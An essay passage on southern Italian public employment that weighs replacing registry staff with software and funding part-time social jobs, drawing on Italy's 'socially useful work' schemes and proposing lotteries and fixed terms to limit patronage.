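In a hypothetical southern Italian town, four registry posts that each cost 30,000 euros a year fall vacant, and the town replaces them with software that costs 15,000 euros a year. The remaining 105,000 euros could fund seven part-time jobs at 15,000 euros each. The new staff could help older residents with online applications, visit people who live alone or keep the library open in the evening. More households would have an income, and nearly all the money would stay in the town. But the treasury would save nothing, and none of the seven jobs would support a family as well as a registry post did.

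Italy's "socially useful work" schemes are a warning. From the 1980s, they gave unemployed people, many of them in the South, temporary work in public bodies. Governments kept extending the schemes while the workers asked for proper contracts, which some waited more than twenty years to get. Like fixed-term staff, people in that position depend on whichever politician promises the next extension.

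A better scheme would stop mayors from choosing who gets the jobs, for example by drawing lots among people who have been out of work for a year. It would also set in advance how long a job lasts and what happens when it ends. These rules would remove much of the jobs' political value, so mayors might prefer to leave things as they are.

Openness would also remove the disguise that Alesina and colleagues say made southern hiring acceptable to northern taxpayers. If the budget had a line for social employment in Calabria, voters in Milan could see what it cost and vote for a party that promised to abolish it.
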